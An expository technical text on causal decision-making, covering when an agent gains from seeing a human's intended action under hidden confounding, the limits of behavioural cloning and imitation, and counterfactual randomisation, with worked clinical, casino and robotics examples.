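If the human's choice depends only on things the agent also sees, the advice adds nothing. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this by turning any policy that uses advice into one that does equally well without it. Suppose the physician looked only at the hormone level, and prescribed the drug for 30% of patients with a low level and 80% of those with a high one. An agent that knew these percentages could randomly generate a recommendation with the same probabilities and respond to it as the advised agent responds to the physician's. Neither recommendation depends on the patient's mood or wealth, so the outcomes have the same probabilities in both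 cases.

The paper also concludes that advice is indispensable whenever it carries some information about the hidden state. This is too strong, because the information may not change the decision. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2022) gives the exact condition for a single choice between two treatments. Advice raises the best achievable reward only if, among some set of patients who look alike to the agent, the human would choose one treatment for some and the other for the rest, and the drug does more good than harm in one of these groups and more harm than good in the other.

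The treatment problem clearly meets this condition. Among patients with a low hormone level, the drug raises the chance of a healthy outcome by 0.6 for those the physician would not give it to, and lowers that chance by 0.6 for those she would. For a series of decisions, the comparison must also include the effect on later visits.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where informative advice can fail the test. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to the rest. Age also determines who recovers. With one choice of numbers, treatment 0 cures the youngest 40% of patients and treatment 1 only the youngest 20%. Treatment 1 looks better in the clinic's records, with a recovery rate of 25% against zero, because treatment 0 went only to patients whom neither treatment cures. If everyone received the same treatment,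 40% would recover with treatment 0 and 20% with treatment 1.

Suppose an agent in this clinic can't see a patient's age but learns which treatment the physician intends to give. With treatment 0, the patient has a 50% chance of recovery if the physician intends treatment 1, and no chance if the physician intends treatment 0. The intention is therefore very informative about the patient's prospects, but it doesn't change the agent's choice. Treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 for both groups, so the agent gives it to everyone and 40% recover, the same share as when it doesn't know the physician's intention.

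### Competent advisers and informative ones

It is natural to judge an adviser by how well she would do on her own. The treatment problem shows why this can mislead. Keep the patients and the two tables, and replace the physician with others who follow different rules:

| Physician's rule | Physician alone | Agent that sees her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worse treatment, as in the original | 0.223 | 0.823 |
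| A coin flip | 0.523 | 0.539 |
| The best rule based on the hormone level alone | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Always the better treatment | 0.823 | 0.823 |

The physician who flips a coin gets better results than the original one, and the one who relies on the hormone level does better still, but neither helps the agent. The worst and best physicians are equally useful, because an agent that knows their rules can work out the same thing from either.

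The original physician is helpful because she is consistently wrong. She picks the inferior treatment in all eight combinations of hormone level, mood and wealth, which is worse than random guessing. She could hardly do this without having the relevant information, since a merely careless physician's results would be closer to random guessing.

Wang and colleagues made the point with a different example, in which rewards can be negative and one number sets how often the adviser's choice matches a hidden variable. An adviser whose choice always matches the variable earns 0.6 on average when acting alone, and one whose choice never matches it earns −0.6. An agent without advice earns 0.4, and either adviser raises that to 1.0. An adviser whose choice matches half the time adds nothing. Their formula also implies that advice makes no difference when the choice matches between 30% and 70% of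 the time. Advice in that range can give the agent some information, but too little to change what it does.

Real physicians are unlikely to be wrong this reliably. However, a physician who notices important things about patients but draws poor conclusions from them may be more valuable to an agent than a colleague who gets better results and relies on the chart.

### Why more trials do not help

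Observing the outcome of each visit doesn't help the unassisted agent work out the hidden state at the next one, because mood and wealth take new random values each time. Suppose the agent gives the drug to a patient with a low hormone level and the patient turns out healthy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drug was the right choice at that visit rises from 0.5 to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.25), or about 0.77. At the next visit, the probability that the drug is the right choice is 0.5 again.

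Zhang and Bareinboim proved in the workshop paper that the history gives an unassisted agent no useful information beyond the present hormone level. Once the agent sets the treatment, earlier visits can influence the present one only through the hormone level, which the agent can see. For this agent, the problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with two states. The planning experiment is consistent with this. A planner that treated the problem as a POMDP and kept track of its beliefs earned 12,164, against 12,162 for one that used only the current hormone level.

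Further trials only improve the agent's estimates of how well each treatment works on average. Storing the physician's past advice wouldn't help either. Each recommendation applies only to the visit at which she gave it, so the agent needs her advice at every visit.

This last point depends on what the hidden variables affect. Zhang and Bareinboim also consider a variant where some of the fresh hidden values influence both the present hormone level and the physician's choice. An agent without advice still gains nothing from its history in this variant, but an agent with advice can. It can use an earlier recommendation and the hormone level that followed to infer one of the hidden values behind the physician's present choice, which makes that choice easier to interpret.

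### Hidden variables that persist

Researchers who work with medical records call a hidden variable *memoryless* if the past provides no further information about it once the current observed state is known. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) describes this as the most common assumption in earlier work on learning from such records, and contrasts memoryless variables with those that have memory. Whether the hidden variable has memory determines whether an agent's own experience can eventually replace the human.

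If the patient's mood and wealth never changed after the first visit, the agent could keep what it learned. One healthy outcome with the drug at a low hormone level would again raise the probability that the drug suits this patient to 0.77, and a second would raise it to 0.92. The physician's advice would therefore be valuable mainly during the first few visits.

Wealth is an odd choice for a variable that changes at random between visits. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives socioeconomic status as a standard example of a hidden variable that persists, and passing distress or discomfort as a plausible example of one that doesn't. If wealth persisted in the treatment problem and only mood changed, the unassisted agent could work out the patient's wealth and raise its long-run average slightly, from 0.539 to about 0.575.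 For a wealthy patient with a low hormone level, the drug works 60% of the time and withholding it works 50% of the time, averaged over mood. For a poor patient, the two figures swap.

That is still far below the 0.823 available with the physician's advice, because the right treatment depends on how wealth and mood combine. The agent would also be slow to reach that lower value, since it would typically need roughly 150 visits to become 95% sure of a patient's wealth from outcomes that differ by only ten percentage points. So even if a variable persists and can in principle be inferred, the agent may not learn it soon enough for the patient to benefit.

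Designers can use the records to tell which kind of hidden variable they face. Bruns-Smith and Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, hidden variables that affect the human's choices are memoryless exactly when the recorded states and actions have the Markov property. The main condition is that the hidden variable's different effects don't cancel out in the records. If earlier visits help to predict the next state or the human's next action, even after accounting for the current visit, a hidden variable is persisting between visits. A variable with a short memory, such as an unrecorded side effect of the last dose, can become memoryless once the agent's state includes the previous visit.

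If the records pass this test, a longer history will not give the agent what the human knows. If they fail, the agent may be able to recover some of that knowledge by tracking its beliefs, or the hospital may do better to measure the missing variable.

### Are the numbers rigged?

The example's numbers are contrived so that the two treatments have exactly the same average at each hormone level, which gives the unassisted agent almost no basis for choosing between them. A sceptic could object that the example works only because of this equality, and changing the numbers shows how much the result depends on it.

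When the hormone level is low, the physician withholds the drug from patients whose mood and wealth are both favourable or both unfavourable, and gives it to the rest. The first row below shows the original averages for these two groups, and the other rows change the results for the second group. The last two columns give the best chance of a healthy outcome at that visit.

| Version | Physician would withhold: drug / no drug | Physician would prescribe: drug / no drug | Best without advice | Best with advice |
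|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Drug better on average | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Drug better for everyone | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the second version, the drug is better on average, at 0.65 against 0.45, so an unassisted agent would rightly give it to everyone. Advice still adds 0.10, because the patients to whom the physician would give the drug do better without it.

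The gap disappears only in the third version, where the drug is better for both groups. The physician's intention still predicts how well the patient will do, since the drug works for 85% of one group and 65% of the other, but the agent gives the drug either way. If the figures at a high hormone level follow the same pattern but are all 10 percentage points lower, the drug's effect on later hormone levels is too small to change the agent's choice, and the gap also disappears from the long-run averages.

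Exact cancellation therefore explains why the gap is so large and why the unassisted agent seems so ineffective. But a gap exists whenever the better treatment differs between the two groups, as the condition from Wang and colleagues requires. An invented example can't show how often real decisions meet that condition.

### Is this only the value of an extra sensor?

Another objection is that the result, though correct, is unsurprising, because the physician's intended action is a signal about the hidden state and Howard's value of information already covers such signals. At a low hormone level, this signal is worth 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 for the present decision. A hospital would get the same results if it replaced the physician with a device that lit up whenever she would have prescribed the drug.

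This is correct as far as the arithmetic goes. Zhang and Bareinboim themselves note that the physician's decision acts like an observation in a POMDP, and in the treatment problem their advice-using agent adds x′ to the observed state and then plans with an ordinary MDP method. If someone had already measured how well each treatment works for each intention, the agent could use those figures without any theory of causation.

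The causal reply is that this "sensor" is also the mechanism that normally sets the treatment, so the usual ways of studying the treatment destroy or obscure its reading. A thermometer still shows the temperature after an agent takes over the heating, but a physician replaced by an agent no longer makes a decision for it to observe, unless someone arranges to ask her. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the same problem in randomised trials, where ordinary randomisation replaces the decision that would have occurred naturally with a random one. The paper contrasts this with *counterfactual randomisation*, in which the experimenter records the natural decision first and then assigns the actual treatment at random. The idea goes back to *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl).

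In an ordinary randomised trial among patients with a low hormone level, 55% would do well with the drug and 55% without it. In the hospital's own records, the figure would be 25% for both. From either source alone, the choice of treatment appears to make no difference, yet the right choice raises the chance of a healthy outcome to 85%. The hospital can work this out by combining the two sources, using a calculation that Stensrud and colleagues give for choices between two treatments. The physician prescribes the drug for half of these patients, and 25% of that half do well. Since 55% do well when everyone takes the drug, the rate with the drug in the other half must be (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.85.

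That last figure is the drug's success rate among patients from whom the physician would have withheld it. Park and Lee place such counterfactual quantities on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, above observations and the results of interventions. Data from the two lower levels are enough here because there are only two treatments, which leaves one unknown in the calculation. With three or more, estimating the effect of overriding the physician would generally require counterfactual randomisation or further assumptions. A designer who thought of the physician as just another sensor might not think to compare the trial with the records.

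The comparison with a sensor also fails because people react to how others treat their advice. The best agent in this problem contradicts the physician at every visit. Laurendeau and colleagues warn that people who are repeatedly overruled may stop reporting their intentions reliably, and that someone whose choice will never take effect has little reason to think about it. If the physician noticed the pattern and began to state the opposite of what she believed, an agent that kept reversing her advice would go from following the best policy in the table to following the worst.

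Their own proposal is to let the human decide until overriding her becomes worthwhile, and then to hand over permanently to an algorithm, which can use her earlier choices but doesn't ask for new ones. This suits problems in which those choices reveal something lasting about the patient. In the treatment problem, a permanent handover would lose nearly all of the benefit. The agent could reverse the physician's choice once, with an 85% chance of success at a low hormone level, but from the next visit on it would again not know the patient's mood or wealth, and its average would fall back to 0.539.

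## What records and demonstrations of the human cannot supply

A hospital that cannot ask the physician at every visit might train a program on her past decisions instead. The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, in which an agent learns to copy a demonstrator's action in each observed situation. Even with many records of a good demonstrator, the agent may do no better than choosing at random when part of the state is hidden.

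### Cloning a perfect expert

Suppose an expert takes over from the physician in the treatment problem and always picks the better treatment. Her long-run average is 0.823. The hospital records only the hormone level and her decision.

At either hormone level, the drug is the better treatment for two of the four equally likely combinations of mood and wealth, so the expert prescribes it to half of the patients at each level. A clone that fits her records perfectly also prescribes it to half, but it has no information about which half needs it, so it averages 0.523, the same as random treatment.

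More demonstrations do not help. With a thousand records, the clone's estimate of how often the expert prescribes the drug will usually be within three percentage points of 50%, and with a million records, within a tenth of a point. In both cases, the clone prescribes the drug at random with a probability of about 50%. A more sophisticated copying method could gain very little, because no policy based on the hormone level alone averages more than 0.539.

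The clone's results do not depend on how good the demonstrator was. Like the expert, the original physician prescribes the drug to half of the patients at each hormone level, though she picks the worse treatment every time. The next hormone level depends only on the present one and the treatment, so her records would look like the expert's. A clone of either averages 0.523, which is 0.3 below the expert and 0.3 above the original physician. If the records included outcomes, they would show which demonstrator was better, but the clone still could not predict what either would choose for the next patient.

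### A casino that exploits its gamblers' habits

An agent that runs its own experiments can get stuck in the same way. Bareinboim and colleagues showed this in 2015 with an invented casino that has two slot machines. A gambler's natural choice depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking, each of which is true half the time. The casino has studied these habits, detects drunkenness with sensors, and sets the payouts so that each gambler is drawn to the worse machine. The table shows the chance of winning, with the gambler's natural choice in bold.

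| Gambler and lights | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | **10%** | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | **10%** |
| Drunk, not blinking | 40% | **20%** |
| Drunk, blinking | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine, although the law requires at least 30%. State inspectors test the machines by paying gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. Both machines then pay out 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

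Bareinboim and colleagues also tried several standard algorithms for *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. These algorithms estimate each machine's average payout. Because the averages are equal, the algorithms picked the better machine only half the time, however long they played.

The comparison of a trial with records that worked in the treatment problem also exposes the casino's trick. Half of all gamblers are inclined to play machine 1. When the inspectors send everyone there, that half wins 15% of the time, as usual. If q is the winning rate of the other half, then

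0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

so q is 0.45. The same calculation works for machine 2. Gamblers would win three times as often if they played the machine they were about to reject.

This can also happen when the machines' averages differ. In a second version of the casino, machine 1 pays 40% and machine 2 pays 15% to gamblers who choose for themselves, while under random assignment they pay 35% and 37.5%. The gamblers' own results favour machine 1, but the trial slightly favours machine 2. By the same subtraction, gamblers inclined towards machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those inclined towards machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1. Going against one's inclination therefore wins 45% of the time on average, which beats playing either machine every time.

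### Randomising within groups that share an intention

The subtraction works only because there are two machines. With three, there are nine winning rates to find, one for each combination of intended and actual machine. Records supply the three rates for gamblers who play the machine they intended to. The other six remain unknown, and an ordinary trial gives only three equations for them.

Bareinboim and colleagues get around this with counterfactual randomisation, recording each gambler's intention just before assigning her a machine at random. They then compare machines among gamblers who had the same intention, which gives every rate directly, for any number of machines.

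They built this idea into Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. The next table gives the average number of wins lost over 1,000 plays, compared with always choosing the better machine.

| Version of Thompson sampling | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores intentions | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses intentions | 11.0 | 13.4 |
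| Uses intentions and past records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure is almost exactly the expected loss from random play, 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 150. The last version starts with good estimates of what happens when gamblers follow their inclinations, so it mainly has to learn what happens when they don't. It also gives extra weight to whichever machine looks better, so the records may not account for all of the improvement.

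Past records speed up the advised agent's learning in the treatment problem for the same reason. They show how well the physician's choices turn out, but only experiments, or a calculation like the one above, can show what would have happened if someone had overruled her.

### Which counterfactual experiments are possible

In 2025, Raghavan and Bareinboim worked out the limits of counterfactual randomisation. They start from the premise that a person can go through any given process only once. For example, nobody can observe the results of two alternative treatments for the same patient at the same visit.

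Their algorithm takes a causal diagram and a list of what the experimenter can randomise. It checks whether a proposed set of measurements would require running the same process twice under different conditions. If not, the experimenter can collect the data directly, even if the answer can't be calculated from records and ordinary trials.

Some of these experiments reveal more than an intention does. In an example from the paper, a woman tries to stay within a daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. Each evening, she can note whether she feels like using a computer or a phone, log in on a randomly chosen one to see which advertisements appear, and then decide which to use for the evening.

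| How she chooses the device | Evenings within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Chooses at random | 70% |
| Takes her inclination into account | 75% |
| Takes her inclination and the advertisements into account | 80% |

Raghavan and Bareinboim proved that no other measurable information would improve on the last strategy in bandit problems with this causal structure. The numbers come from an invented model. The method needs a correct causal diagram and an experimenter who can set the device for the advertisements separately from the device for the rest of the evening, and many real situations would not allow that separation.

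### Why the rule still needs a live intention

Suppose the hospital has randomised treatments within intention groups for years, and knows that the program should always do the opposite of what the original physician intends. If she retires, the rule is still correct, but the hospital can't apply it without knowing what she would intend for each new patient.

The hospital could train a model of the physician and give its predictions to the program. But a model given only the hormone level would predict the drug correctly at most half the time. Doing the opposite of a random prediction is still random, so the program would average 0.523. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore describe the agent's disadvantage as independent of how many interactions or demonstrations it has had.

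An agent can also benefit from a live decision without observing it, by letting it take effect. Lee and Bareinboim (2018) give a small example in *Structural Causal Bandits*. A hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the action, if left alone, always takes the opposite value. The reward is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore always earns 1 if it does nothing, but averages 0.5 if it sets the action itself, to either value.

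They also show that a bandit algorithm that always sets every variable it controls may never find the best option, because that option involves leaving a variable alone. With the expert who always picks the better treatment, the program could reach 0.823 by not interfering. With the original physician, it would have to find out what she intends and act against it.

### When copying works

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022), a program learns when to accelerate from drone footage of cars on a motorway. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver can see. In the simplest numerical version, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a perfect clone of the driver earns 0.5.

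Accelerating affects the reward in the same way for the clone as for the driver. The tail light creates a second connection between action and reward, because it influences what the driver does and also determines whether doing so is a good idea. The clone loses that connection. Zhang and colleagues proved that a causal diagram guarantees successful copying exactly when the learner can observe some set of variables that accounts for every connection of this second kind. Formally, action and reward must be independent given that set once all arrows leaving the action are removed from the diagram. The learner should then copy how the demonstrator's actions depend on those variables.

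A hidden variable is therefore harmless if it influences the demonstrator's choice but has no other link to the reward. If the physician prescribed the drug more often on Mondays, and Monday's patients were no different from the rest, a clone that didn't know the day would get the same results as she did.

Giving a clone more information can make it worse. In one driving simulation, the reward depended partly on the weather, but the demonstrator's actions did not. A clone that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the distribution of the demonstrator's rewards with an error of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 2. A second clone, which also used the braking of a car to the left, had an error of 0.29. The weather also affected that car's braking, so the second clone's actions came to depend on the weather.

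When the diagram doesn't guarantee that the learner can match the demonstrator, the recorded data sometimes still make a match possible. The learner needs a recorded result, such as a laboratory value, through which the action has its entire effect on the reward. It can then look for a policy that produces the same distribution of laboratory values as the demonstrator's policy, even if the two policies choose different actions. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this approach had an error of 0.06, compared with 0.19 for simple cloning. It doesn't work in the treatment problem, where no such policy exists.

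### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a clone sees less than its teacher but imitates it as closely as it can, it chooses each action with the teacher's average probability over all the states that look alike to the clone. The paper calls the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*.

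Averaging many good decisions can produce a bad one. In a test called Poisoned Doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with an unknown code. Of the unlocked doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions change from one episode to the next. The teacher knows where the best door is and goes to it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to pick an unlocked door at random. With four doors, it earns (2 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −0.67, on average. It could have earned 1 by learning the code, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

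A second example shows that a teacher who already knows where the goal is never demonstrates how to search. The student starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. The teacher walks directly to the goal, going left in half of the episodes and right in the other half. A student that clones the teacher therefore wanders left and right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the clone needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average.

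Weihs and colleagues proposed ADVISOR, which trains an extra copy of the student purely by imitation. The student imitates the teacher where this copy can reproduce the teacher's choices, and learns mostly from rewards elsewhere. In Poisoned Doors, pure imitation scored −0.59, pure reinforcement learning scored 0 because it never found the code, and ADVISOR-based training scored 1. A score of 1 is the most a student can earn without knowing which door is best, and half of what the teacher earns.

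ADVISOR also did well in simulated homes. It reached a given coordinate 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. It found a given type of object 30% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning (32%) but more often than imitation (14%). The teachers in these experiments were computer programs with access to maps or similar information, so the results concern differences in information rather than the quirks of human teachers.

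### When a clone treats its own actions as evidence

A clone with memory can try to work out the hidden state as it goes along, but its own past actions can mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A *sequence model*, a program that predicts what comes next in a series of events, learns from records of the expert's choices and what she found.

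When the expert picks box 1, the model correctly predicts that the prize will be there. When the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random, because the expert chose each box half the time. It then treats its own choice as if it were hers and predicts with certainty that the prize will be in that box, although the true probability is one half.

Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the model's own actions as interventions, in Pearl's sense of setting a variable from outside. Write θ for the box that contains the prize and a for the box that the model opens. Then

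P(θ = a | a) = 1, but P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

The first formula is right if the expert chose the box, and the second if the model did. Records of boxes and prizes alone are not enough to determine which formula to use, because they could look the same if opening a box caused the prize to appear in it. In that case, the model would be right to expect a prize every time. With the second formula, the model predicts accurately, but the model still finds the prize only half the time.

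### When history reveals the hidden state

If the hidden state stays the same for long enough, a learner that interprets its history correctly can eventually do as well as the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this with a task of repeatedly choosing among five options, one of which is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows the correct option and usually picks it. The learner doesn't know it, but after every choice it receives feedback on whether it was right, which is sometimes false.

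Suppose the expert picks the correct option 90% of the time and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner starts by picking option 1 at random, and the signal is "wrong". If the learner treats this choice as its own, the probability that option 1 is correct falls from 0.2 to

0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.10.

If it treats the choice as the expert's, it also has to consider how likely the expert was to pick option 1. That probability is 0.9 if option 1 is correct, and 0.025 if any other option is. The result is

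(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

So the learner becomes much more confident in option 1 after a signal that it was wrong. It will probably pick option 1 again and count that choice as further evidence. Each repetition multiplies the odds of option 1 against any other option by 36, while a "wrong" signal divides them by only 2.3. If the signal were false 1% of the time, it would divide them by 99, and the learner would soon switch to another option.

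This explains the sharp transitions in the experiment. Depending on the error rates, the cloning method either matched the expert or stuck to its first choice. When it stuck to its first choice, it was right only one time in five, even after 2,000 steps. A method that treated the learner's actions as its own matched the expert in every setting where the signal was at all informative.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated running robots, whose target speed was visible only to the expert. Giving the cloning method the last five steps of history made it perform worse. The same history did not harm *DAgger*, a method in which the learner acts and the expert names the action she would have taken in each situation the learner reaches. DAgger therefore needs an expert available throughout training, while methods that practise in the environment and compare their results with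 the expert's do not.

The paper's guarantee for these methods concerns average reward over a very long episode, in which early mistakes hardly matter, though they would matter to a patient whose first few treatments were wrong. The guarantee also requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden state. Swamy and colleagues note that history cannot help when the hidden state keeps changing and shows its effects for only one step. DAgger would therefore not help in the treatment problem, where the expert's correct answers would still split evenly at each hormone level.

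Designers often have only fixed records of what the human did. For this case, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden variables that the expert observes from those the expert does not. In their airline pricing example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the records omit. The final prices also include fluctuating operating costs that the staff did not know about when they set the margins. A clone with access to past prices can mistake lasting effects of these costs for deliberate decisions by the staff.

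Their method assumes that such noise is added to the expert's action and that its influence dies out after a known number of steps, k. The history up to k steps ago then helps predict the present situation but is unrelated to the present noise. By fitting the policy to what this older history predicts, the learner can separate the expert's decisions from the noise. In simulations, including several robot tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones. It becomes less reliable as k grows, because older history is less useful for predicting the present.

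Removing the noise does not give the learner the expert's private knowledge. Shao and colleagues define their target as the expert's average action given the full history. If past prices reveal the season, this average will be close to the expert's actual action. In the treatment problem, the average would again be an even split between the two treatments.

### Teachers that see the full state

Engineers often create this kind of inequality on purpose. A simulator contains the complete state, so they can train a teacher with access to all of it, then train a student to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot would observe. This method, called *privileged expert distillation*, usually makes learning faster because the teacher can learn how to act without also having to interpret camera images.

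Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied when distillation works better than ordinary reinforcement learning from the student's own observations. In their theoretical model, where each observation identifies the state correctly except with a small probability δ, which method works better depends on how predictably the state changes.

If the present state and action fully determine the next state, evidence about the state builds up. With two possible states and a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, a single reading leaves a 10% chance of error, the majority of three readings is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. The student soon has almost as much information as the teacher. Song and colleagues proved that an ideal student's total loss is then at most proportional to δ, however long the task lasts.

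When the state changes largely at random, old readings are of little use. In the extreme case, each state is drawn independently of earlier ones, as mood and wealth are in the treatment problem. However long its memory, the student then has a 10% chance of misreading the state at every step, so it misreads ten states on average in a task of a hundred steps. The paper proves that in some environments of this kind, no student can closely reproduce the teacher's behaviour, however many past observations it uses.

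Imitation can add errors beyond those caused by the sensor. Suppose both states are equally likely at each step and the right action is to match the state. After a reading of A, the teacher would choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. A student that reproduces these proportions is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A student trained on rewards learns to choose A every time after that reading and is right 90% of the time, so only the sensor's errors remain.

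Song and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning on simulated walking and running tasks, where students saw only a few recent images. When movement was fully predictable, distillation with DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and reached them sooner than reinforcement learning. They then added random noise to the robots' motors in the two harder tasks. At higher noise levels, reinforcement learning overtook distillation. Letting the student see more past images sometimes improved reinforcement learning further but did not help distillation.

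They also found that students in a noisy environment did better with teachers trained under heavier noise than with teachers trained in that same environment. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid robot with moderate motor noise and slight for a robot dog. This is probably because heavier noise leads a teacher to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two such states does the student less harm. The advantage disappeared when the student's environment had no motor noise.

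## How an agent can read a suggestion as evidence

An agent that uses advice needs the physician's decision for each new patient and a way to interpret it. By Bayes' rule, a suggestion is evidence for a state if the human is more likely to make it in that state than in others. So the agent needs P(x′ | z), the probability of each suggestion in each state. Its full model doesn't contain these probabilities because they depend on the person. Zhang and Bareinboim take them from the human's actual decision rule, or instead learn directly what follows each suggestion. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) estimates the probabilities from the agent's own policy, without any knowledge of the human.

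### Adding the intended action to the state

In the treatment problem, the agent can use the physician's intention as another observation about the patient. It then has four observed states instead of two, because each hormone level can occur with an intention to give the drug or to withhold it. Once the agent knows the chance of a healthy outcome and the next-state probabilities for each treatment, it can plan as in any MDP.

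If the agent knows the physician's rule, it can compute these figures in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the hormone level is low and the physician intends to withhold the drug. The agent first finds the hidden states that fit her intention (cheerful and wealthy, or unhappy and poor). It then replaces her choice with the treatment it is considering, in this case the drug. Finally, it averages the drug's success rates in those two states, 90% and 80%, to get the 85% found earlier.

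The agent calculates the next state's probabilities in the same way. With the drug, a low level stays low with probability 0.7, and at the next visit the physician is equally likely to intend either treatment, so each of the two low states has probability 0.35 and each of the two high states has probability 0.15.

An agent that doesn't know her rule can estimate the same figures by counterfactual randomisation, as Zhang and Bareinboim propose in the workshop paper. This works only if she keeps following the rule.

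This approach multiplies the number of states by the number of actions, which takes far less computation than planning with beliefs. Medical statisticians also use it. Laurendeau and colleagues note that treatment rules based on a person's intended treatment are called *superoptimal regimes* because they can outperform the best rule that uses only the other recorded data. The agent can also use its own intention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that stops just before acting, notes what it was about to do, and then deliberates.

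### When the current intention is not enough

The workshop paper warns that this method does not always work when the human's choice depends only on the current state. Zhang and Bareinboim proved that it works when the hidden values are new at each step and influence only the human's choice, the reward and the next observed state. The proof fails for the variant in which some of them also influence the current observed state. For example, the stress that worsens a patient's mood today might also have raised today's hormone level.

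Their counterexample has two hidden values at each step, here called a and c. All the variables are 0 or 1, and a and c are each 0 with probability 0.6. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The human's choice and the next observed state are

x′ = a ⊕ c ⊕ s,

s_next = x ⊕ a ⊕ c_next ⊕ s.

To predict the next state, the agent needs to know a. From s and x′ alone, it can work out only whether a and c are equal. But at the first step s equals c, so the agent can work out both hidden values, a and c. At the second step, it can use them to undo their effect on the new observed state, which gives it the new c and then the new a.

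An agent that remembers the first step can therefore predict the third observed state correctly 60% of the time. If a coin flip decided the first action, an agent that uses only the second step's s and x′ is right 52% of the time. The same pair can follow different histories that lead to different predictions, so it is not a complete state. The workshop paper says that a learning algorithm that treats the pair as one may never converge on a policy.

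### Updating a belief with the intended action

In the general case, the agent has to keep a belief about the hidden state, and the human's intention becomes another reading. Let x be the action the agent has just taken, o the reading that follows and x′ the human's intention at the new step. The new belief is

$$b'(z') \propto P(x' \mid z')\,P(o \mid z', x)\,\sum_{z} T(z, x, z')\, b(z),$$

where ∝ means that the agent still has to divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The only change from the ordinary belief update is the first factor, the probability that the human would choose x′ in that state. If she follows a fixed rule, the factor is 1 or 0, and her intention rules out every state in which she would have chosen differently.

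For the patient whose laboratory test came back "resistant", the program had weights of 0.48 for resistance and 0.08 for responsiveness. Suppose the physician would prescribe the drug to 80% of responsive patients and 10% of resistant ones, and that she judges independently of the test. If she intends to prescribe it, the weights become 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048 and 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064, and the probability of resistance falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Because resistance persists, her opinion also affects the next visit, where the program starts from a probability of resistance of 0.54 instead of 0.89.

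The 80% and 10% figures are hard to obtain. They can't be calculated from the hospital's records, which show what the physician prescribed but not which patients were resistant. Someone would have to study how she makes decisions, and repeat the study for her successor.

### Finding the states that would explain a suggestion

Asmar and Kochenderfer avoid that work by assuming that the human wants what the agent wants and is reasonably good at getting it. In their example, a pilot is flying low and knows of another aircraft to the left when an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. The pilot would normally avoid turning towards traffic, so he or she considers what could justify the turn, such as high ground ahead.

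The agent reasons in the same way. For each state, it asks what its own policy would recommend if it knew that it was in that state. States whose recommendation matches the suggestion become more likely. The belief update has the same form as before, but P(x′ | z) is now an estimate. The simpler of their two estimates is the *scaled rational* one:

$$P(x' \mid z) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } x' = \pi(z) \\[2pt] \dfrac{1-\tau}{n-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

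where π(z) is the action that the agent's policy would choose in state z, n is the number of actions, and τ (tau) expresses how far the agent trusts the human.

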